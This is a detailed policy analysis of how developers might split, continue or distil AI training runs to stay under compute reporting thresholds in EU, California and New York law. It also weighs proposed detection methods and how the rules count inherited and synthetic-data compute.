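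DiLoCo produces a somewhat worse model than joint training does with the same computation. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging the diverging copies gives a worse update than calculating one jointly. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central weakness and tries to fix it with techniques from research on merging finished models. The two methods are closely related, since DiLoCo in effect merges the copies repeatedly during training.

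Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. The same trend gives a factor of about 1.24 for three sites. By this rough estimate, a developer that spread 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP over three clusters would get a model about as good as one trained at one site with 2.2 × 10^25. The law counts the operations the chips perform, so parallel splitting raises the counted compute for a given capability. A developer that intends to report truthfully therefore has no reason to split a run this way to get under the threshold.

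Developers also have reasons to distribute training that have nothing to do with reporting thresholds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two practices that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their machines and nobody is in overall charge.

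Developers usually distribute training across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a feasible run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. Distributed training can also be more reliable. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team let each group of chips train independently so that a fault in one would not stop the rest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a single group that could keep running with fewer chips after a failure did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for sixteen independent groups. In real but much smaller experiments, the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Because developers have these reasons to spread a run over several sites,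 a regulator can infer little about their intentions from the fact that they did so.

### Rahman's estimate for a hidden run

Using a computer model fitted to published experiments, Rahman found that a determined developer could train a large AI model over ordinary internet connections on many small clusters, each too small for any registration rule yet proposed. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for the EU threshold and $3.8 billion for California's, and concludes that distributed training leaves an "enforcement gap" in present methods of governing compute.

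Rahman estimates that, at the EU threshold, such a run would cost about three times as much as training in one place. The $31 million run would match 10^25 FLOP of training in a single data centre, but its chips would have to perform nearly three times as many operations. Small clusters also limit the size of the model. After adjusting for that, Rahman estimates that the result equals a well-proportioned run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre. For the $3.8 billion run, the adjusted figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the nominal total. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models anyway to make them cheaper to run.

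These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates. Those experiments used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and Rahman applies the estimates to as many as 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Its results were better than Rahman had assumed, which is some reason to take the general conclusion seriously even if the dollar figures are wrong.

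Rahman's countermeasures exploit the fact that a scattered operation needs more chips, premises and staff than a central one, and so leaves more purchase records and more people who could report it. Rahman recommends a registry of AI chips with checks on their location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and ordinary financial investigation. Rahman also recommends requiring clusters with a lot of memory to register, even when their computing speed is below the limit. That rule alone would raise the cost of a hidden run at the EU threshold by about half. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed as too burdensome for everyone else, and monitoring of internet traffic as too easy to defeat.

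Not all of the recommended measures would work immediately. Most chips already in use lack the features that location checks require. A whistleblower scheme needs no new hardware, but it would reveal little about a project run by a foreign state. Barnett adds that governments could require monitoring of smaller clusters, though this would make tracking more intrusive.

### Adding the pieces back together

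Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training, and that these providers know who their customers are. They also assume a provider can record how many chips a customer used, for how long, how fast the chips exchanged data, and how much traffic went in and out, all without seeing the customer's code or training data. Providers would share this information with each other or with a regulator. Finally, developers would want to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that took much longer would be out of date.

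The method's first step sorts jobs by their total operations, their speed and the bandwidth between their machines. A job counts as possible training if any of these figures is high, and as training if all three are. The cut-off for total operations has to be far below the legal threshold to catch fragments. Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24 for a legal threshold of 10^26. The second step adds up each customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, along with jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

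With a cut-off of 10^23, the method would easily detect each effort of 9 × 10^24 in the EU example and add three successive ones to get 2.7 × 10^25. It would give the same total if the customer had trained three unrelated models in succession, because it measures how much computing a customer has done, not what the computing produced. An inspector would still have to find out whether the customer had trained one model or three.

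Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but they base this on argument and did not test the method on real workloads. Their case is strongest for sequential splitting, where dividing a run leaves its total computation unchanged. They also point out that disguising a job can add false activity but cannot reduce the computation that training needs.

To detect parallel splitting, they rely on the traffic between sites, which they argue would remain large and regular even if it were reduced a thousandfold. The distributed experiments they cite involved models of up to a billion parameters, and this part of the argument is already dated. Rahman, working from more recent results, thinks the traffic of a hidden run could pass unnoticed. Kryś and colleagues also expect that developers could mask the traffic pattern.

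Seferis and Fist note that their detection method fails in one case, when the parts of a model train almost independently and the developer combines them at the end (the merger in the third row of the table). The EU rule on merged weights expressly covers this case, so the law is clear about it even though the proposed method is weakest there.

The assumptions raise problems too. Seferis and Fist describe information sharing between providers as only partly in place, and Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly. A method that adds up each customer's jobs will also fail to combine those of related companies unless somebody has linked the companies. Some developers also own their chips. xAI, for example, built its own data centre in Memphis, so no independent cloud company can report on what happens there.

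The first step of the method has at least had a practical test. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip and disguised the training as something else in 421 of them. The program was right 98.2% of the time overall. On kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, its average accuracy was about 92%, but accuracy on the hardest kinds ranged from 43% to 87%. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training.

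That is encouraging for a screening tool whose errors an inspector can correct. But the tests used at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier run uses many thousands. The approach also assumes that nobody tampers with the readings. A cloud company can largely prevent its tenants from doing so, but a developer with its own data centre could tamper with them unless the chips prevented it.

### Whether large runs stay visible

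In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that decentralised training might make compute thresholds unworkable. He was mainly concerned with proposals that data centres check the identity of large customers. If a rule applies only above a certain amount of compute, he wrote, anyone who wants to avoid it knows how small to make the pieces. Ball did not expect the leading American companies to do this and doubted that training would ever spread across millions of home computers. He was also unsure whether a run could span data centres owned by different companies or mix different kinds of chip. But he expected progress because almost everyone in the field had a reason to make decentralised training work, and later experiments have shown progress on mixing chips, at least.

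*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader version of the argument from a critic named Mueller, who says AI compute is "just distributed computing" and governing it would require total control of the world's computers. The article concedes that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a March 2025 article in Transformer, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. They said only about a dozen companies own data centres that can supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents from them on a large scale. Epoch AI's figures support their argument. At the end of 2025, the largest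 models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Internet training was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI did not expect it to catch up this decade.

This argument is convincing for frontier runs, but the EU threshold is now below the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins on home computers, had enough raw computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the EU threshold, although AI training would use such a network far less efficiently. Far more than a dozen companies could also afford the $31 million in Rahman's estimate. It would be much harder to buy $3.8 billion of chips for a run at California's threshold without anyone noticing. The visibility of large runs therefore protects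 the American thresholds better than the European one.

For now, the expense is a deterrent at either level. Rahman calls it "economically unpalatable", and a company would triple its computing bill to escape the legal duties only if it considered them very costly. Reinforcement learning may weaken this deterrent. Much of the work consists of generating answers for the model to learn from, which machines can do with little communication between them, and the Transformer article names this as the development most likely to weaken Heim and Pilz's case. The EU guidelines count the computation used to generate those answers, but it is also the easiest part of training to distribute.

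## Staged, continued and modified training

A developer can keep training a finished model, building on what the earlier training achieved. A model released below a threshold can therefore become as capable as one above it after a small second round of training. If a single developer carries out every round, the EU guidelines and California's SB 53 add up the compute from all of them. This is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the company that does the later training may have no connection with the original developer and may not know how much compute it used.

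### Building on a trained model

A developer can build on a trained model through continued pretraining, which gives it more of the broad data it first learned from, or through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer can also add parameters to the model or start a new model from its weights. Each resulting model has inherited compute, meaning the operations that produced the weights it started from.

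*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold, but training the existing model further on general-purpose data might work about as well, and the added compute would be below the threshold on its own. If the first stage took 7 × 10^25 operations and the second took 5 × 10^25, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, although neither stage reached the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110.

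The order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The Secretary of Commerce could have settled this when defining the technical conditions for reporting, but had not done so by the time Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. President Trump later revoked the order. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, expressly includes fine-tuning in cumulative training compute.

Adding the word "cumulative" to the American rule would have closed the gap, but Pistillo and Villalobos thought it would cover too many minor modifications. Most fine-tuning used very little compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several. They wanted to separate ordinary refinement from retraining labelled as fine-tuning.

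The 15% comes from data in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that chance variation in a model's prediction error is about 1%, so a fall of 2% is the smallest they could confidently call an improvement. They then calculated how much more compute would produce it:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up.

This calculation treats fine-tuning as extra pretraining and measures only general ability. Much less training, if well chosen, can greatly improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute. The rule would also let total training compute exceed the threshold, since a model pretrained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations could receive another 1.3 × 10^25 without any of it counting. Now that developers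 put far more compute into reinforcement learning, ordinary post-training may exceed 15%, so the figure separates refinement from retraining less well than it did.

### Enlarging a model or reusing its weights

In model expansion, a developer copies a small model's trained parameters into part of a larger model and then trains the larger one. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of training compute. Savings varied even within one method, LiGO, which saved 44.7% on one language model and 22.5% on another.

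Expansion creates two problems for a threshold. First, two stages can each be below the threshold but exceed it together, which cumulative counting solves. Second, expansion can reduce the total compute needed to reach a capability, so a developer could stay below the threshold even if the regulator counts every operation. Suppose a capability takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach from scratch. If expansion saves 50%, a developer could reach it with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Counting the small model's training may hardly change this. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the enlarged model needed about half the usual compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total.

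One proposal is to lower the threshold for expanded models to match the compute saved. For a 50% saving, the EU threshold would fall to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the American one to 5 × 10^25. Allowing for the largest reported saving would lower them to 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. But a single discount doesn't fit such a wide range of savings. A model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after a 20% saving would be equivalent to one trained from scratch with about 3.1 × 10^24, yet the 2 × 10^24 threshold would catch it. The evidence also predates 2025 and comes largely from models that are small by current standards. A developer planning a frontier run could not assume the same savings, and a regulator could not easily verify them.

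For other kinds of reuse, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a larger correction. They would lower the thresholds tenfold for all reused models, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. They group distillation, in which a new model learns from another's outputs, with techniques that use an old reinforcement-learning system to give a new one a head start. In one set of experiments, the head start reduced the compute needed to match the old system by a factor of 10 to 15, but reduced the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. A tenfold cut therefore seems too large for a developer that wants to surpass its old model, which is the usual reason for training a new one.

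Neither the executive order nor the AI Act said how to treat reuse. The European Commission later addressed reused weights by counting all the compute used to train them. Suppose a model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch needs only 5 × 10^24 when it starts from old weights. If the old weights took 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 and the model is above the 10^25 threshold. If they took 4 × 10^24, the total is 9 × 10^24 and it is below. Full counting therefore catches reuse of models that took a lot of compute to train, but it can miss cases where the old model saves much more compute than it took to train. Lowering the threshold as well would partly count the old weights' contribution twice.

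### The EU's one-third rule

The inherited total matters only if somebody is responsible for the new model. Under the guidelines, an outside company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change. The test applies only to downstream modifiers, companies that are independent of the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, stresses that the original provider can never rely on it.

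It isn't always obvious who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The European Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

The test uses a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. But this lets very large modifications stay below the limit. One third of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could modify that model with more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold and still not become a provider. The Commission does not show how it arrived at one third. By Pistillo and Villalobos's formula, a third more compute would lower prediction error by about 4%, twice the change they considered detectable. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at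 present and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

If the original developer has not published its compute, the modifier should try to estimate it. If it cannot, the guidelines supply a fixed figure:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original is a model with systemic risk.
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The second figure can severely penalize a modifier that does not know the original compute. For a base model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it is one-ninetieth of the true one-third figure. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for evidence of the original compute and to estimate it generously, since a higher estimate lets it do more training. A developer near 10^25 FLOP would instead prefer a low estimate.

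A modifier that becomes a provider need only describe the modification in its technical documentation, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need only cover the data it added. The systemic-risk duties are heavier and can apply to a modifier only once it has become a provider. If the original was already a model with systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. Otherwise, the new provider must apply the ordinary 10^25 test, which includes inherited compute.

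### One base model and two modifiers

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A second company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. A third company then adds another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. All the compute goes directly into updating parameters, and each company knows what the others used.

| Who does the training | Added compute as a share of the base | Compute behind the result | Position under the EU guidelines |
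|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer trains the base | – | 9.0 × 10^24 | Provider with general-purpose duties |
| Second company adds 2.5 × 10^24 | 28% | 1.15 × 10^25 | Not a provider; no model duties |
| Third company adds 2.5 × 10^24 | 28% | 1.40 × 10^25 | Not a provider; no model duties |
| One outside company does both steps | 56% | 1.40 × 10^25 | Provider with systemic-risk duties |
| Original developer does both steps | Test does not apply | 1.40 × 10^25 | Provider with systemic-risk duties |

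After the first modification, the model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has to notify the Commission or assess systemic risk. The original developer trained a model below the threshold and did not commission the extra work. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its own training content. The second company used less than one third of the base model's compute, so it does not count as a provider under the guidelines, and the same is true of the third. Both may have duties for products they build with the model, but those are separate from the duties for the model itself.

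If one outside company does both steps, its combined modification uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, above the one-third figure of 3 × 10^24. The modification passes that figure a fifth of the way through the second step, when the total is already above 10^25. If the company planned both steps from the beginning, it may have to notify the Commission before any training starts.

This result assumes that the company must add together the compute from its two steps. The guidelines do not expressly require this, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% proposal does. A company could argue that it made two modifications, each below one third. That argument would be weak, because it would let a company avoid the rule by pausing between steps, but adding a sentence to the guidelines would rule it out.

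The guidelines are also somewhat unclear about what "the original model" means for the third company. Its 2.5 × 10^24 is 28% of the first base and 22% of the model it received, both below one third. If it had used 3.5 × 10^24, the shares would have been 39% and 30%, and it would have been a provider only under the comparison with the first base. Comparing each step with the model received would allow a series of independent companies to increase the total by up to a third each time. Three such steps could take a base of 9 × 10^24 to about 2.1 × 10^25.

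The base for the one-third test may also be smaller than the original developer's total compute, because for a model without systemic risk the European Commission counts only the compute that directly updates parameters. If the original developer had used 2 × 10^24 of its 9 × 10^24 to generate training data, the base would be 7 × 10^24. The second company's modification would then exceed one third of the base, so the company would become a provider, and the inherited compute would put its model over 10^25.

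Many companies can afford work on this scale. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.8 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that costs $2.6 million to $5.3 million.

The one-third rule has a reasonable justification when the base model is above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider's own assessment should cover smaller modifications. But a developer whose model is below the threshold has no duty to make that assessment. The gap is therefore most serious for base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where a single modification below one third can take the total over the threshold. A 15% test would cover both modifiers in the example.

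The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the one-third threshold is only an indicator. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a general-purpose model and markets it under their own name, and a court might apply that definition to the second company. The Commission can also designate a model it considers sufficiently capable.

### Inherited compute in California

California's legislators first tried a separate threshold for fine-tuning in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A fine-tuned model would have become a newly covered model only if its base was already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted at all if the base was below 10^26 operations. A developer could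 have trained a base model to just under the main threshold and then fine-tuned it past that point.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dropped the separate threshold and counts a preceding model's original training together with later modifications. That total applies to the model, but the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the definition of a frontier model. It is unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model has "used" the compute that went into training the original.

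Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the law seems to count the compute used to train the original model. Curl's example is Airbnb, a home-rental company that makes extensive use of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the model's original training had used enough compute, Airbnb might become a frontier developer, even though the fine-tuning itself might have taken a tiny fraction of that compute. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report regularly to the state, summarizing any assessments of such risks from its internal use of the model.

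Available estimates suggest the example was hypothetical, since Epoch AI's list of models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 included no Qwen model. But Airbnb could not have confirmed from Alibaba's figures that Qwen was below the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed the model's training compute. SB 53 has no fallback rule for cases where the base model's compute is unknown.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, takes the opposite view, that the words "has used" limit the duties to a company's own compute. A large company could then avoid them by licensing another firm's base model and customising it. A reader replied that the bill expressly includes the original training run. Both readings have some support in the text. The narrower one fits the definition of a frontier developer better, and it still gives the rule on preceding models a purpose, because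 that rule would cover a developer that continues training its own model. The broader one is supported by the California Legislature's direction that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

Multiplying every figure in the earlier example by ten shows the difference. Training the base model then takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and each modification adds 2.5 × 10^25. On Curl's reading, the first modifier becomes a frontier developer, because the total reaches 1.15 × 10^26. On the narrower reading, neither modifier does, so the result would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Even one outside company that carried out both modifications would stay outside the law, because it would have used only 5 × 10^25 operations itself, whereas the EU's one-third rule would cover it.

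Curl acknowledges that if inherited compute is left out, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which made coding, legal and chatbot products, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. Counting all of it, however, could cover too many companies, including many outside the technology industry. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, any of which might want to customise a model.

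As a compromise, Curl would count all the compute but limit the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but exclude Airbnb. This test works for those companies but would be harder to apply to a bank or retailer with a large AI team. Requiring the modifier to contribute a minimum share of the compute would exempt Airbnb without classifying its business. However, a company can do a great deal of training below a high minimum, as the EU example shows. A minimum of 15% would leave less room for this than one third.

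Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could adopt the compromise, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature. The department took public comments until June 2026 for its first set of recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces. By law, the department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. A rule based on inherited compute does poorly on all three when the original developer keeps its compute figure secret. Counting only the modifier's own compute would make the rule easier to apply, but several companies could then modify the most capable open-weight models in turn without any of them becoming responsible.

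## Distillation and synthetic data from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can give the student much of the teacher's ability without reusing any of its weights. Training the student may take only a few percent of the teacher's training compute, so the student can come close to a regulated model in ability while its own compute stays far below the threshold. Whether the student legally falls below the threshold depends on how much of the teacher's compute the law counts toward the student's total.

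### From probabilities to generated text

In ordinary pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a passage, and the training program adjusts the model to favor the token that did follow. If the passage is "She poured herself a cup of" and the next word is "tea", the program pushes the probability of "tea" toward 100% and all the others toward zero, even though "coffee" would have been almost as good.

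In distillation, the teacher reads the same passage and produces its own probabilities, perhaps 55% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and 10% spread over other words. The program then adjusts the student to match the whole set by minimising

loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, but with p equal to 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. With a teacher, each passage gives the student information about many possible continuations instead of one.

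This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling access to its model may not provide. A second method needs only text. The developer sends the teacher prompts, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest as if people had written them. The text shows only the token the teacher chose at each point, so the student learns less from each token, but the developer can choose the subjects and check the answers before training. Text produced this way is one kind of synthetic data.

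### How close a student can get

DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, was an early success. According to an essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. BERT is tiny by present standards, but leading developers now use distillation too. Meta, for instance, used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

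In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more systematically. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, its training data and the teacher's error. A student learned more efficiently from an existing teacher than from ordinary text, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training did at least as well. Researchers still disagree about why distillation helps. Some think the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong tokens carry useful information, while others think a teacher's targets are just less noisy than raw text.

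Past some point, stronger teachers produced worse students because the teachers' probabilities became too hard for a small model to imitate, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Busbridge and colleagues list several model families that improved with distillation, including Google's Gemma, but also a 2024 study in which distilled models performed worse than models trained without distillation.

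The most important finding for thresholds is that ordinary training gives a better model than distillation for the same total compute if a developer has no teacher yet and wants only one student. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. It therefore works largely by moving compute from the student's training run to the teacher's. The developer's total appears to fall sharply if a law counts only the student's run, but a developer that builds a teacher for a single student saves nothing if the law counts all the compute.

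These experiments were small. Even training the largest model on the largest amount of data would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the EU threshold. They also measured prediction error, which is only a rough guide to whether a student can match its teacher at a difficult task such as finding security flaws.

### One student under three counting rules

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The teacher then generates 5 × 10^12 tokens, and the developer trains a student with 10^11 parameters on those tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and generation takes two.

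| What the rule counts | Added compute | Student's total | EU threshold (10^25) | State thresholds (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Also the generation of its data | 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Also the teacher's training | 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.33 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

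The student is the same in every row, but the highest total is 44 times the lowest. Training the student takes 2.5% of the compute used to train the teacher. Generating the student's data takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher has ten times as many parameters. The figures would be the same if the teacher instead processed 5 × 10^12 tokens of existing text and supplied probabilities, since processing a token also takes about two operations per parameter.

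Generation compute depends heavily on how much text the developer discards. If the teacher generated ten times as much text and the developer kept the best tenth, generation would take 10^26 FLOP. The student's total would then be 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, above the state thresholds even without counting the teacher's training. A developer that discarded nothing could generate and train on about 3.8 trillion tokens before the student's total passed 10^25 FLOP.

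### What the EU guidelines count

The European Commission uses the middle rule. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the operations used to generate the data, including data it discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. This follows Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute. The student model in the earlier example therefore has a total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would presume that it poses systemic risk.

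The Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. This changes little in the example, because the student is already above the threshold and the teacher is subject to separate obligations if released in the EU. The exemption matters more when both models are below 10^25 FLOP. A developer could train a teacher with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then use another 8 × 10^24 to generate data and train a student. The student's abilities would depend on 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of compute, but the developer would not have to notify the Commission about either model.

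A court might reject the exemption in some cases. Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and building a teacher model only to train one student model fits that description well. A provider that followed the guidelines could still argue strongly that it had acted in good faith.

Distillation from probabilities is less clearly covered, because the rule on synthetic data refers to operations used to generate data, and the teacher may just be processing text that already exists. The teacher's operations still contribute to the student's capabilities, so they seem to count under the Commission's general rule. Codistillation, which Meta used for Llama 4 Maverick, is a harder case because the teacher and student are trained at the same time. The teacher has to calculate its probabilities for its own training, so the student can use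 them with almost no extra compute. A provider could argue that these operations belong to the teacher's training and are exempt.

The exception for public data leaves a wider gap. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but the wording doesn't require that someone else made the data. If the developer in the example published its 5 trillion tokens before training the student, the student's total would arguably fall from 1.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^24. The Commission could reply that a developer would almost certainly recognise its own data. Publication would also give competitors a dataset that took 10^25 FLOP to make, which is probably the better deterrent. The rule that Casper and colleagues proposed would close the gap by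 counting anything a developer itself released in recent months.

The Commission also exempts experiments in generating data "that fail and whose results are discarded", although discarded samples otherwise count. A developer that rejects 90% of a batch must therefore count the whole batch, but one that rejects all of it can call the batch a failed experiment and count none. A developer near the threshold thus has an incentive to accept or reject data in whole batches. An auditor would need the developer's records to tell a real experiment from a part of the production process that performed badly.

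Developers also use models to prepare training data in ways that are hard to describe as generating it. Epoch AI lists rating and filtering text, adding reasoning steps to existing problems, and building practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 did. The general rule seems to cover all of this work, which can use a lot of compute. A filtering model with 10 billion parameters that read 10^14 tokens would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold.

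### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft's German subsidiary sent a position paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the paper's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft asked for the rule on synthetic data to be dropped, arguing that the compute used to generate such data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. It wrote that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the part they do use.

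The final guidelines, published less than four weeks later, largely avoid this difficulty. They count discarded data, so a provider doesn't have to work out which operations produced the samples it kept. It needs the number of tokens the teacher generated for the project and the teacher's active parameter count, and a company that runs its own teacher can record both. Microsoft's paper itself says that providers will have to track training compute anyway, for instance to calculate energy use.

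The objection is stronger when a company accumulates synthetic text over several years, using different teacher models, and trains many models on it. The company may have no records for old batches, and the guidelines do not specify whether each new model must count the operations used to generate all the stored text or only the batches it was trained on. A similar problem arises when a company trains on answers its model originally wrote for customers, because the operations generated the training data but the company would have performed them anyway.

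A provider in that position can estimate the compute, and the Commission's 30% margin allows for some error. How far off the estimate can be depends on the share of synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. If Microsoft had estimated the generation compute at half its true value, the total would have been less than 15% too low. In the worked example, the same mistake would give 8 × 10^24 instead of 1.3 × 10^25, which is outside the margin and wrongly puts the model below the threshold.

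Microsoft's argument therefore supports a simple estimation method, and perhaps an exemption for small amounts of synthetic data. It does not support excluding generation compute altogether, which would remove 77% of the student's total in the example. Microsoft also asked for the threshold to rise to 10^26, which would put the student below it whether or not generation compute counts.

Exceeding the threshold may create fairly little extra work for the developer of such a student. Microsoft's paper describes a provision for "safely derived models" in the third draft of the EU's code of practice. A provider that had already assessed a teacher's systemic risks would not have had to repeat the work for a distilled model that was no more capable and raised no new risks. A provision like this reduces such a provider's incentive to game the count.

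### The clause New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed that year, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate text set no minimum cost for distilled models, so it would have covered even a distilled model that cost a few hundred dollars to train.

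The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covered training on the larger model's probabilities as well as on text it generated. Whether the smaller model was covered depended on the larger model's status, so nobody had to add the two models' training compute together.

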